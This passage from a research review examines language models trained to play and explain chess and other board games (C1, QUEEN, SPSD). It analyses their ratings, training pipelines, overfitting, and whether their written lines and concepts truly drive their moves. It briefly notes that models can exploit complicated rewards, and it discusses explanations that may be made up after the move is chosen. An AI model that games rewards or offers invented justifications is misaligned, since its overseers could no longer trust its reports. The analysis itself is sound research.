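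Ethan Tang suggests rewarding correct reasoning as well as the correct move. Tang and colleagues prefer a simple reward because models can exploit complicated ones, and giving half credit for moves with the right starting or landing square lowered C1's accuracy from 40.9% to 39.3%. But researchers can check explanations without rewarding them. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes chess texts made of separate claims that a program can verify, and measures how often a model chooses the move that its own text gave the highest win rate. C1 doesn't write win rates, but a program could check many of its sentences, such as a claim that the knight on g4 protects h2.

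## QUEEN: explanations rebuilt from the positions one move ahead

C1's teacher explained moves that an engine had already chosen. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues instead built explanations from the positions that candidate moves lead to. Their chess model, QUEEN, explains each of these positions, and another language model merges the explanations into one about the original position. They then train QUEEN to write the merged explanation directly. When it plays, QUEEN receives only the current position and runs no search.

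Each explanation contains a discussion of the position, a best move, the expected line of play, up to four promising moves and an evaluation in pawns. A program can therefore check the line separately from the move, which wasn't possible with C1.

### Teaching a language model to read Leela

QUEEN combines SmolLM3, a general 3-billion-parameter language model, with BT5, a 240-million-parameter chess network from the Leela family. Sixteen connecting blocks give the language model access to BT5's activations for the 64 squares at every word it generates. These activations come from all stages of BT5's processing. Bhaskar and colleagues first froze both networks and trained only the connecting blocks and some new vocabulary for squares and pieces.

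The model was trained in four stages on questions about chess boards. A program generated the answers, so they were always correct. For questions about later boards, the prompt gave one to eight moves, and the model had to work out the resulting position from Leela's activations for the original board.

| Stage | Example | Correct on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
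| Possible moves on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Pieces on a later board | After a given bishop move, what is on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves on a later board | After a given pawn move, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

This is unusually direct evidence that a language model learned the dynamics of its environment. At this stage, the model could follow a stated sequence of moves almost perfectly. But the questions always supplied the moves, so they didn't test whether it could predict a good reply.

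### One round of training

To teach the model the format, Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on 8,402 explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, each of which recommended a legal move that was not a mistake. As before, a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.

Seven rounds of further training followed. Each began with about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish, and went through these steps:

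1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are bad, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst one.
2. A program makes each of the three moves, and the model explains each resulting position from scratch.
3. Stockfish checks the recommended move and the evaluation in each new explanation. If one is badly wrong, the process starts again from that position, for up to five attempts.
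4. The program selects the candidate that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation. It also cuts each expected line off just before its first illegal move or mistake.
5. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into an explanation of the original position.
6. Stockfish compares the new line with the model's original line at the first move where they differ. If the new move is worse, the program discards the text.
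7. The model trains on the remaining texts by SFT.

Suppose the original line was knight, pawn, bishop, and the new one is knight, pawn, rook. Stockfish then compares the bishop move with the rook move in the position after the first two moves, and doesn't compare anything later.

Between 150,000 and 285,000 texts survived each round. Step 3 selects positions just beyond the model's ability, where it does well one move later but can still improve its explanation of the current position. The model isn't improving unaided, since Stockfish is involved at almost every step. But most of the moves in the merged lines are the model's own, because each line is the selected candidate followed by the surviving part of the continuation the model predicted.

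### A Bellman update with words attached

Bhaskar and colleagues compare this procedure to the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. For a game in which two players alternate and one's gain is the other's loss, the update is

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\left[-V_k(T(s,a))\right]$$

where $V_k(s)$ is the value of position $s$ in round $k$ for the player to move, and $T(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next.

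Suppose the model's first choice in a position is to capture a pawn, and it rates the position at +0.8. It then evaluates, from the opponent's side, the positions after three candidate moves, giving +1.0 after the capture, 0.0 after a check and −0.5 after a rook move. Reversing the signs gives the moves' values for the player, which are −1.0, 0.0 and +0.5. The rook move is best, and the position's value falls from +0.8 to +0.5.

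In the next round, a move from an earlier position may lead to this same one. It then counts as −0.5 for the player who made that move, instead of −0.8 under the old estimate. Each round looks only one move ahead, but repeated rounds can bring in consequences from later in the game. With hundreds of thousands of positions, the same one will rarely recur exactly, so the model also has to apply what it learned to similar positions.

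The explanations move up the tree in the same way. If the capture fails because of a fork, that reason passes from the later position's explanation to the earlier one's. After each merge, the program replaces the evaluation number with Stockfish's own, so numerical errors don't build up from round to round, but no step corrects the words.

### What raised the rating

Bhaskar and colleagues estimated the model's rating after each round from 32 games against eight engines. They also trained a version whose first explanations came from a program instead of GPT-5.6-Sol, and reported that version's ratings for three rounds.

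| First explanations | Before the rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 | 2539 | 2434 | 2559 | 2697 |
| Search program with templates | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 | | | | |

The final model is far stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201) and GPT-5.6-Sol (2071), but weaker than the Leela network it reads. With so few games, each rating has a margin of error of well over 100 points, so chance could explain the drop in the fifth round but not the total rise of 915 points.

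The version that learned from a program was first trained on compressed traces of real searches. The program ran an alpha-beta search and added tempting mistakes from Maia-1100, a network that imitates weaker human players. It then described the branches in stock phrases, and called one line better than another only when the branches it had described justified this. The model started 333 points ahead and was still 151 ahead after three rounds. Well-founded lines may have mattered more than good prose, but such texts are also easy to produce, so the model may have had more of them. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, verbal descriptions of alpha-beta search harmed the model, but that model could not consult a chess network.

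Two ablations tested the model as it stood before the seven rounds. The full model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% for a version that received the board as text instead of Leela's activations and 1.3% for a version that had the activations but skipped the board questions. Both ablated versions were rated 514, the same as C1 after it lost every game. Leela apparently supplies most of the chess knowledge at this stage, and a few thousand explanations are not enough to teach a language model to read Leela's activations.

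These ablations don't show how much the merged explanations contributed to the later gains. The rise to 2697 could come largely from training on more than a million well-chosen moves. Testing this would require a control trained for seven rounds on the same positions with only the selected moves, or with the moves and lines but no prose.

### Sound moves with flawed lines

Two measures published by Bhaskar and colleagues allow a closer look at the model's foresight: how often the first move was free of mistakes, and how often the entire expected line was, including the opponent's moves. Because a clean line has to start with a sound move, subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of positions where a sound move came with a flawed line. They used the same 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 general positions as in the comparison with C1.

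| Model | Tactical: first move | Tactical: whole line | Gap | General: first move | General: whole line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 22.8 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 15.6 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 16.8 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 17.9 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 26.5 |

QUEEN scores best on both sets but also has the largest gaps. In nearly a third of the general positions, it recommends a reasonable move but supports it with a line in which at least one player makes a mistake.

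Part of the difference arises because a model that finds more sound moves has more chances to follow one with a bad line. When the first move was sound, QUEEN's line was flawed in 24.9% of tactical positions and Gemini's in 18.9%. In general positions the rates were 31.4% and 29.2%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest rates, at 33.5% in tactical positions and 36.0% in general ones. QUEEN also found the right first move in more puzzles, and the extra puzzles were probably harder, with lines that are harder to get right.

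Still, there is good reason to expect QUEEN's moves to be better than its lines. The general models ran at a high reasoning setting, so they could reason at length before writing a line. QUEEN starts its explanation immediately, and Leela processes only the original board. The first move can draw directly on Leela's assessment of that board. For later moves, the language model must track the changing position itself, with whatever help Leela's internal look-ahead provides.

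*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes LLAMIA, a related model that can use its chess network, Leela, again as it goes. It can make a move on an imagined board and get Leela's activations for the new position. This might make its later moves more reliable, but Bhaskar and colleagues could not test LLAMIA because its developers had not released it.

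QUEEN can't have learned its flawed lines from the merged texts alone. The program had cut every line in those texts before its first mistake, so the model trained on lines almost entirely free of mistakes, at least as judged by a shorter Stockfish search than the one used in the tests. It learned to write lines that look like these. In principle, it could also have learned to stop early in positions where its lines tend to go wrong, since those were the lines the program cut short. The results suggest that it learned this only in part, if at all.

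A flawed line may be an ordinary error rather than a confabulation, since the model could have followed the position correctly and misjudged one reply. The gap measures unreliable foresight, but we can't infer from it how the model produced the flawed lines.

### How length and the definition of a mistake affect the gap

A longer line has more moves that could be wrong. In the example that Bhaskar and colleagues publish, QUEEN's line has seven moves, counting both sides. If all its lines on general positions were this long, and the six moves after a sound first move were equally reliable, each of the six would have to be sound about 94% of the time to give the observed 31% of flawed lines. With the same reliability and only three later moves, 17% of the lines would be flawed.

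Part of the difference between models could therefore come from how far ahead each one writes. Bhaskar and colleagues report that QUEEN's analysis covers 30.0 moves on average, compared with 23.8 for GPT-5.6-Sol, but these counts include side variations. A fair comparison would score every model on the same number of moves.

The definition of a mistake also matters, because a 10-percentage-point drop in winning chances represents different amounts of material in different positions. Under the formula Lichess uses to convert engine scores into win percentages, a player in a level position makes a mistake by losing about 1.1 pawns. A player ten pawns ahead can lose about 4.7 pawns before it counts as a mistake, and a player whose chances are already below 10% can't make one.

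This may help explain why the gaps are smaller in tactical puzzles. After the winning move, the game is often decided, so later inaccuracies by either side affect the score less. In a balanced position, the same inaccuracies could make the line count as flawed. However, a line can contain several drops of 9 points without any of them counting, so a clean line can still be a poor prediction.

### How false chess concepts survive

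GPT-5.6-Sol graded QUEEN's explanations on the same five-point scale as C1's. QUEEN scored 3.51 for the moves and variations it discussed, about the same as GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini. It scored 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, below all three general models, even though one of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, is a much weaker player. The concept grades call for some caution because GPT-5.6-Sol gave the highest one to its own explanations.

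QUEEN's published example includes the claim that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Stockfish would not catch this error, because the claim doesn't recommend a move.

The merging step is designed to keep such claims. Its prompt instructs Qwen to act as a faithful editor, using only the three explanations and not repairing their analysis. This prevents Qwen from adding made-up claims, but if one of the explanations calls a harmless move a fork, the merged text can repeat it. The model then trains on that text and may make the same mistake in the next round, when its explanations are merged again. Qwen can also make mistakes when it turns explanations written from the opponent's side into one written from the player's side.

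A controlled experiment on school mathematics illustrates the effect of checking only part of a text. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for five rounds on its own solutions. With no filter, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.2%. When Zhang kept every solution with a correct answer, accuracy peaked at 86.6% in the third round, then slipped to 85.8%. When solutions also had to pass a program's checks of their arithmetic and the consistency of their steps, accuracy rose in every round and reached 91.0%. These checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers.

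QUEEN's training falls between the last two cases, since it checks the moves and numbers but none of the concepts. This fits its results, in which the model plays well but uses concepts poorly. However, Bhaskar and colleagues graded only the finished model, so we don't know whether false concepts became more common over the seven rounds or were present from the start.

False claims can also arise without any merging. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's answers to medical exam questions. Its accuracy, measured on the most common of 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But the share of its reasoning steps that another model judged to contain a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts who checked 450 steps without knowing their source each found that this share rose by about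 13 points.

Only 17.3% of the teacher's steps contained errors, so copying alone doesn't explain the student's errors. Jiang and colleagues think the risk arises when a short answer barely constrains a long explanation and the student is capable enough to imitate expert writing without the knowledge behind it. A chess move is also a short answer.

Programs could check some of QUEEN's concepts, much as Stockfish checks its moves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write each concept as a small program that returns true or false for a position. A good concept should be true in new positions that follow the better move, and false in positions that follow a weaker move and in similar positions where the advantage is gone. A concept's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

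The models' own concepts scored poorly on this test. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 6.2%, although it had the highest grade for concepts in QUEEN's evaluation. Many of the proposed concepts were true but irrelevant, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". When the models chose from concepts that they had first tested on 200,000 positions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose to 20.5%. A check of this kind in QUEEN's training would have to test both whether a claim is true and whether it is relevant to the quality of the move.

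### Does QUEEN only justify Leela's choice?

QUEEN could have learned to read Leela's top move from Leela's activations and write a plausible explanation for it. Harini and colleagues similarly found that a version of LLAMIA that received Leela's output only as text ended up following the engine whatever the task.

To test for this shortcut, Bhaskar and colleagues chose 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were within 3 percentage points of the best. QUEEN played Leela's first choice in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five moves in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They conclude that QUEEN does not simply reproduce Leela's choice.

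The test rules out perfect copying, but an imperfect copy would give much the same result. When several moves are about equally good, a small error in reading Leela's ranking of them can change the choice, and no filter would penalise the error. A player who picked at random from five good moves would agree with Leela at most a fifth of the time, and QUEEN's rate is more than double that. Positions with only one good move would be no better as a test, because two strong players would agree there anyway. Positions where Leela is wrong and QUEEN is right would be more informative.

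QUEEN also reads Leela's earlier layers, which may rank a different move first. In the older Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the middle layers' ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking. A move that differs from Leela's final choice could therefore still come directly from one of these layers. Those layers play poorly on their own, so copying their moves can't explain QUEEN's strength, but it could explain some of its disagreements with Leela in positions where many moves are good enough.

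A larger problem is that the test concerns only where the move came from. QUEEN could choose a move independently of Leela and still make up the reasons afterwards. Its training texts encourage this order. The merging prompt marks one move as mandatory, and Qwen has to present it as best even if the three explanations seem to favour another. The program compared the candidates before marking that move, so the texts report the result of a real comparison, but the student is trained only on an explanation that leads to a fixed conclusion. In the published example, QUEEN names the best move before giving the lines that are supposed to support it.

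Parfenova's experiments on other models come closer to testing the explanations themselves. Parfenova removed the moves from GPT-4.1-mini's chess explanations and asked two other models to work out which move each explanation defended. The models did only slightly better with the explanations than with the board alone. Parfenova also gave a model an explanation from an unrelated puzzle before it ranked the legal moves. For two of three styles of explanation, this lowered the share of puzzles in which the model ranked the correct move in its top three by 16 to 18 percentage points. So text can influence a model's choice of move even when it contains no relevant reasons.

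## Self-Play Search Distillation: game-search records and a control without search

The QUEEN study had no control trained on the moves alone. Self-Play Search Distillation (SPSD), a method from September 2026, has roughly this kind of control. Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on records of game searches, and separately trained the same models on moves from a simple program that follows fixed rules and never searches. They then tested both versions on unfamiliar games and on mathematics.

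### From fifty simulations to three sentences

The search records come from four board games: Connect 4, Domineering (players place dominoes until one player can't), a simplified Othello, and Tic-Tac-Chess, where each player puts three queens on a 3-by-3 board and then slides them to form a line. For each game, a network learned by playing against itself using MuZero-style search. Unlike AlphaZero, which searches with the actual rules, MuZero uses a learned model of the game, so its search can include transitions that the rules don't allow.

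To make the records, the trained experts played both sides and ran 50 simulations for every decision. Each game began with up to eight random moves for variety. A program then replayed each record under the real rules. It discarded the record if the chosen move failed. If only an alternative or a reply failed, it removed that branch and kept the rest.

The program turns what is left into a short text that mentions at most two moves, the chosen one $a^*$ and the most-visited alternative $a^{\text{alt}}$. It follows the chosen move by at most one opponent reply. The value of a move is

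$$Q(a) = r(s,a) + \sigma\,V(T(s,a))$$

where $r$ is any immediate reward, $V$ is the expert's estimate for the next position, and $\sigma$ is −1 if the opponent moves next and +1 otherwise. The text compares the two moves only if $Q(a^*)$ is at least 0.05 higher than $Q(a^{\text{alt}})$, or if the replay ends in a better result for the chosen move. The numbers themselves never appear.

*SPSD Variants opsd*, a dataset from the same project, contains many of these texts. In one, the player chooses e4 because it "comes out clearly on top", while the tempting move b1 "comes out about even", and because the player is still a little ahead after the opponent's best reply. About 54% of the texts about moves are this detailed. The rest are short, cautious statements such as "Drops a disc into column 4, and the position is playable."

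These traces are extremely compressed. They give verdicts on one or two moves and often don't name the opponent's best reply. A student that writes such a text can't use it to calculate, because the text records no intermediate positions. The student has to produce a verdict such as "clearly on top" directly from the board, so at best the verdict expresses an amortised judgement.

A fifth of the training examples are questions about the board, answered by a program. They ask what is on a cell, whether a move is legal, how many immediate winning moves the opponent has, how many legal moves there are, what those moves are, and what a cell will contain after a given move. The last kind teaches the game's dynamics directly. Molfetta and colleagues report wins, legal moves and maths scores, but not how well the trained models answered these questions, so we have no direct measure of whether the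 models learned the dynamics.

### What replaying the moves can't check

Replaying the moves in a text can confirm that they are legal and that a claimed win is real, but it can't confirm a verdict like "a little ahead", which is the expert's own estimate, and the experts are small networks.

One of the paper's published examples recommends column d in a Connect 4 position and includes the false claim that Player 1 will keep a horizontal threat on row 1. Row 1 reads X, O, X, O, X and then two empty cells, so neither player can get four in a row there. The board also has seven Xs and five Os with X to move, which can't happen when players take turns, so the text can't have come from a replayed game. Someone probably wrote it to illustrate the format. A reader who checked only whether column d was a legal move would miss these errors.

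### Two ways to use the texts

In the SFT runs, the model learns to write the text and the move. The on-policy runs use self-distillation, with the text in a frozen teacher's prompt. The student is given the rules, the whole board and a list of legal moves, so the teacher's only extra information is the results of a search that the student hasn't run.

For each model, the table gives the percentage of matches won on 15 games that were not in the training set, the percentage of answers that were legal moves, and the average percentage score on six sets of maths problems. Qwen3-8B appears twice because it can either reason at length before answering ("thinking on") or answer directly.

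| Model | Untrained | SFT on search texts | On-policy, no search (control) | On-policy, search texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.0 / 65.0 / 24.1 | 20.0 / 34.9 / 30.3 | 35.0 / 70.1 / 33.9 | 45.0 / 75.1 / 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45.0 / 95.0 / 48.3 | 55.0 / 95.0 / 46.8 | 45.0 / 90.0 / 51.0 | 55.0 / 85.0 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.7 / 100 / 74.9 | 16.4 / 30.6 / 75.4 | 55.8 / 100 / 74.9 | 62.7 / 100 / 75.0 |
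| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 / 90.0 / 19.5 | 45.0 / 100 / 20.2 | 50.0 / 100 / 19.3 | 50.0 / 100 / 19.2 |

### Learning the texts and losing the games

A model overfits when it keeps getting better at predicting its training texts but gets worse on new cases. Molfetta and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B-Base through training and saw this pattern under SFT. The model learned the texts quickly, but its play on the new games peaked early and then declined, as did its legal moves and its maths. It still finished above the untrained model in wins and maths, but its share of legal moves fell from 65.0% to 34.9%. The on-policy student improved later in training and finished ahead on all three measures.

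*TMS* (2026) uses the loss to describe a similar decline. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on maths solutions, its training loss fell throughout, but its loss on held-out problems reached a minimum at step 1,000 and then rose. After that, its maths accuracy kept improving slightly, while its score on ARC-C, a separate set of science questions, fell sharply. Overfitting can therefore harm performance on other tasks before it harms performance on the task being trained.

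*TMS* proposes that this happens because the reference texts stay fixed while the model changes. The model comes to favour correct answers that are worded differently from the references, and the loss keeps penalising them. This explanation fits the game texts well, because there are many good ways to explain a Connect 4 move and SFT rewards only one.

According to *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), SFT is efficient when the training texts are close to what the model might write itself, and brittle when the texts are narrow or the training is heavy. The SPSD texts are narrow, since they cover four games in a small stock of phrases. The SPSD paper's appendix gives 100 self-play games as the source for each board game, and a game of Domineering on 36 squares lasts at most 18 moves, so those games contain at most 1,800 positions. Yet Domineering supplied 5,000 examples, supposedly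 from different positions. Either one of these figures is wrong or many positions repeat, which would make the texts even narrower and easier to memorise.

SFT hurt performance in some settings but improved it in others. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 45% to 55% after SFT, the same rate as after on-policy training, and 95% of its moves were legal, compared with 85% for the on-policy student. Llama's share of legal moves rose from 90% to 100%, but its win rate did not increase.

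### The collapse with thinking on

Qwen3-8B with thinking on declined the most. After SFT, its legal moves fell from 100% to 30.6% and its wins from 53.7% to 16.4%. A drop this large would be unlikely to happen by chance, even in a test of only twenty matches.

However, the model may not have become worse at choosing moves. Its wins divided by its share of legal moves come to 0.54 both before and after SFT. This ratio is crude because wins are counted per match and legal moves per answer. But if every answer had the same independent risk of being illegal, few matches would have got past the first several moves, and wins would have fallen much further. The model more likely answered properly throughout some matches and uselessly throughout others. The prompt lists every legal move, so the model only has to copy one. An answer that breaks off early or lacks the required box also counts as a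 failure.

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) observed something similar in four small reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry answers that had no separate reasoning section. The models often stopped producing complete reasoning, but in several settings they remained accurate when they did produce it. The researchers prevented much of the damage by changing the loss so that it no longer rewarded the models for leaving out their reasoning.

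The SPSD texts are also short answers, so they may have taught Qwen3-8B to skip or garble its reasoning. But the maths results rule out a general loss of reasoning ability, because the same model scored 75.4% with thinking on, compared with 74.9% before SFT. If its reasoning broke down, it did so only on prompts that looked like the game prompts it had trained on. Counting how many illegal answers were cut off, lacked a box, or gave a move that wasn't on the list would test this explanation.

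### Is SFT itself to blame?

The SFT and on-policy runs differed in training settings as well as in who wrote the answers. SFT used four times the learning rate and eight times as many examples per step. If both ran for 1,000 steps, as Molfetta and colleagues state, the SFT model saw each text about eight times and the on-policy student saw each prompt about once. But their appendix lists only two passes over the data for SFT, which would take about 240 steps.

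The on-policy runs also used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. *SPSD-SFT*, a model page by LorMolf, who seems to be the paper's first author, describes SFT checkpoints from June 2026 in which training changed every weight. These may not be the exact models in the paper. If they are, part of the difference could come from LoRA, which caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in earlier work on code, cited in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026). A gentler SFT run with LoRA, stopped at its early peak, would have been a fairer comparison.

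Too much on-policy training can also reduce accuracy. Molfetta and colleagues tried other settings on Qwen3-4B-Base, including a teacher that slowly follows the student instead of staying frozen. In one such setup, extending training from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered the maths average from 36.2% to 33.2%. With forward KL as the loss, the average fell to 4.0%. According to the main text, the method minimises exactly this loss, but the table of settings indicates that the main runs used a blend of forward and reverse divergences.

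*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of models learning several tasks in sequence, calls on-policy self-distillation "powerful yet fragile". Its benefit can depend on the size of the model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, whose method SPSD adapts, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. They think a small model makes too little use of the information in its prompt to be a good teacher. In SPSD, by contrast, the smallest model gained most, but it also started with the lowest win rate and had the most to learn about answering in the right form.

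### How much of the gain needed a search?

The control keeps the on-policy procedure but replaces the search texts with short texts about moves the rule-following program chose. The published example describes a disc dropped in column 3 that lands on c5 and completes a vertical line of four, which is accurate for the board shown. It mentions no alternative move and no reply from the opponent.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of the improvement that the control achieved is

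$$\frac{\text{control} - \text{untrained}}{\text{search} - \text{untrained}}$$

The control achieved 67% of the gain in wins, $(35-15)/(45-15)$, and 78% of the gain in maths, $(33.9-24.1)/(36.6-24.1)$. On Molfetta and colleagues' main measure of play, a mean score that counts a draw as half a win, it achieved 81% of the gain (from 15.0 to 35.1, compared with 39.9 for search). This model could therefore make most of its gains without any search content.

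The remaining 10 percentage points of wins are hard to interpret because the test seems to have been very small. Molfetta and colleagues don't say how many matches they played, but all the win rates outside the thinking-on runs are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 matches. In that case, the control won seven and the search-trained model won nine, and the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points. A 10-point difference would need about 190 matches per model to reach two standard errors. The paper also doesn't explain why the search-trained model's mean score of 39.9% is lower than its win rate of 45%. Every win counts as a full point, so this is impossible if both figures cover the same matches.

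Some of the new games also closely resemble the training games. The appendix lists 6-by-6 Othello among them, and the training set included a simplified Othello. At least six of the fifteen, including tic-tac-toe, can be won by lining up three pieces, as in Tic-Tac-Chess. Others are quite different, such as a race between pieces that leap like knights, but the published scores don't separate the two groups.

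In maths, the search-trained model leads the control by 2.7 points. Lowering the learning rate alone raised the maths average by about as much, from 31.9% to 34.5%. The settings used for the main runs gave 31.9% in the learning-rate comparison but 36.6% in the main results, apparently because the evaluation was set up differently. With one training run per condition, the search-trained model's lead could easily be noise.

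The larger gain in maths, which the control shares, may simply come from Qwen3-4B-Base learning to finish its answers properly. Molfetta and colleagues attribute the gain to a reusable pattern of reasoning learned from search. But the model had not been trained to follow instructions, every game example ends with the answer in a box, and the maths tests mark an answer wrong if its format can't be resolved. This would explain why models that already finished their answers properly gained much less from the search texts: 3.1 points for Qwen3-8B with thinking off, 0.1 with thinking on, and a loss of 0.3 for Llama. Training on boxed answers to questions unrelated to games or maths would test this explanation.

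Results from the other models also give the search texts some support. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose 10 points after training on search texts and did not rise after the control. With thinking on, the search-trained version won 6.9 points more often than the control, and for Llama the two tied. Search was ahead in three comparisons and behind in none, so I would guess that the search records help with play, though how much is very uncertain.

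Even a reliable lead would not show that the written comparisons caused it. The search experts probably chose better moves than the rule-following program, and the positions came from different games, so the control changes the moves, the positions and the text together. A stricter control would keep the experts' positions and moves but leave out the comparisons, or swap them between positions, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with maze traces.

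### Training on changed rules

Molfetta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a collection of five games with nine variants of each. In one variant of Connect 4, diagonal lines don't count, and in one variant of Domineering, the player who would normally win loses. The board and move notation stay the same, so the student has to read the rules to know which variant it is playing.

After 1,000 steps, the student trained on varied rules had a mean score of 42.4% on the new games, made 77.3% legal moves and scored 39.2% on maths. The student trained on ordinary rules had 39.9%, 75.1% and 36.6% on the same measures. The first student was ahead at every checkpoint, which is encouraging, but each lead is under 3 points. The figures for ordinary rules come from the main four-game experiment, so the two students trained on somewhat different games as well as different rules.

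Varying the rules during training can teach a model to read them. Lin and colleagues found that varying the face-card values in the card game about making 24 had much the same effect as varying the names of the moves in Sokoban. Success with unseen values rose sharply, while success in fake environments, which depends on ignoring the stated values, fell. SPSD has no equivalent test. Higher scores on other games could mean that the student read the rules more carefully, or only that it had practised on more kinds of position. The variants would make it easy to test this directly, by taking a position where a rule change alters the best move and checking whether the student's move changes too.

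### Agreement with a new search

To test whether the student had acquired something of the experts' search, Molfetta and colleagues compared its moves with those of a new search. They used GPT-5.6 to extract the positions considered and the move chosen from each piece of reasoning. Then they restored the position on the board and ran a 50-simulation search to estimate the chosen move's value and see whether the search preferred the same move. They averaged the move values and the rate of agreement over each match and plotted both against wins, for their own model and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.

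Wins were concentrated in matches where the moves had high values and agreed with the search. For the SPSD model and GPT-5.5, high-value moves were more strongly associated with winning when agreement was also high. Gemini often won with moderate agreement when its moves had high values. Opus 5 won less often than the others even when both move values and agreement were high. Molfetta and colleagues regard the SPSD model's pattern as a behavioural signature of distillation.

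GPT-5.5 shows much the same pattern without having trained on these records, so the pattern is weak evidence of that training. A good search finds good moves, so any player who also finds them will agree with it and tend to win. Some positions also have only one sensible move. According to the paper's appendix, the checkpoint for this analysis was chosen by its agreement with the search, which makes high agreement less informative.

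Agreement on moves also doesn't show whether a model searched or gave an answer it had learned to produce without searching. Anthony and colleagues' Hex network often chose the same move as its teacher without searching. A language model could do the same and then write a sentence about a tempting alternative. Comparing the untrained model, the control and the search-trained model on the same positions would at least show whether the search records brought the student closer to the experts' preferences. To show that the student compares moves by their consequences, researchers would have to change a consequence, in the rules or in the written reasoning, and see whether the student's choice changes.

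## Whether written look-ahead decides the move

A model can write out a line of play and then choose its move for other reasons, much as Leela's last layers sometimes override a solution that its middle layers have found. Comparing the moves with a fresh search, as Molfetta and colleagues did, can't reveal this. Researchers have to compare the moves with the written lines, or edit the text and see whether the move changes. Several studies from 2026 did one or the other, but on general-purpose language models and reasoning models, not on students trained specifically on search records. Their methods would also work on C1 or QUEEN, because they need little more than a trace, a move and a way to run the model again.

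### From a trace to a tree

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The game is rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to play it from memory. The tournament had 1,404 games and 27 models, counting two reasoning settings of the same model separately. The analysis covers the 9,696 complete reasoning traces from 14 of the models, because the developers of the other 13 release only summaries.

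GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree. If a model considers playing at (2,4), expects a reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and also mentions (0,3) as an option, the tree is:

```
(2,4)      candidate
  (1,3)    opponent's reply
  (2,2)    opponent's reply
(0,3)      candidate, no reply considered
```

The instructions told GPT-5 to include only moves that the trace names as possible future moves. It was not to fill in missing replies.

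### Three ways to choose from the same tree

Chen and colleagues then asked which rule best predicts the move from the tree. All their rules use a function $h(s)$ that scores a position without looking ahead. It counts patterns such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces, and adds a bonus for central pieces. They fitted the weights separately to each model's choices.

The full-tree rule is minimax on the written tree. A leaf is worth $h(s)$, and any other position takes its value from the positions $u$ that the trace considers next:

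$$V_{\text{full}}(s)=\max_{u}V_{\text{full}}(u)\ \text{(model's turn)},\qquad V_{\text{full}}(s)=\min_{u}V_{\text{full}}(u)\ \text{(opponent's turn)}$$

The myopic rule scores each candidate immediately after the model's own move and ignores everything deeper, so $V_{\text{myopic}}(s_i)=h(s_i)$ for the position $s_i$ after candidate $i$. The discounted rule mixes the two. At a position where the opponent moves and the trace considers replies, its value is

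$$V_{\gamma}(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{u}V_{\gamma}(u)$$

with a maximum instead of the minimum where the model moves. A $\gamma$ of 0 gives the myopic rule and a $\gamma$ of 1 gives the full-tree rule. Under every rule, the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to $e^{V(s_i)}$.

Suppose a trace considers two candidates with two replies each, and $h$ gives these scores:

| Candidate | Right after the move | After one reply | After the other reply | Full-tree value |
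|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, because A's immediate value is 3 and B's is 2. The full-tree rule gives B a probability of 95%, because the opponent can answer A with a move that leads to −2. Under the discounted rule, A is worth $3-5\gamma$ and B is worth $2-\gamma$, so B becomes the better move when $\gamma$ rises above 0.25.

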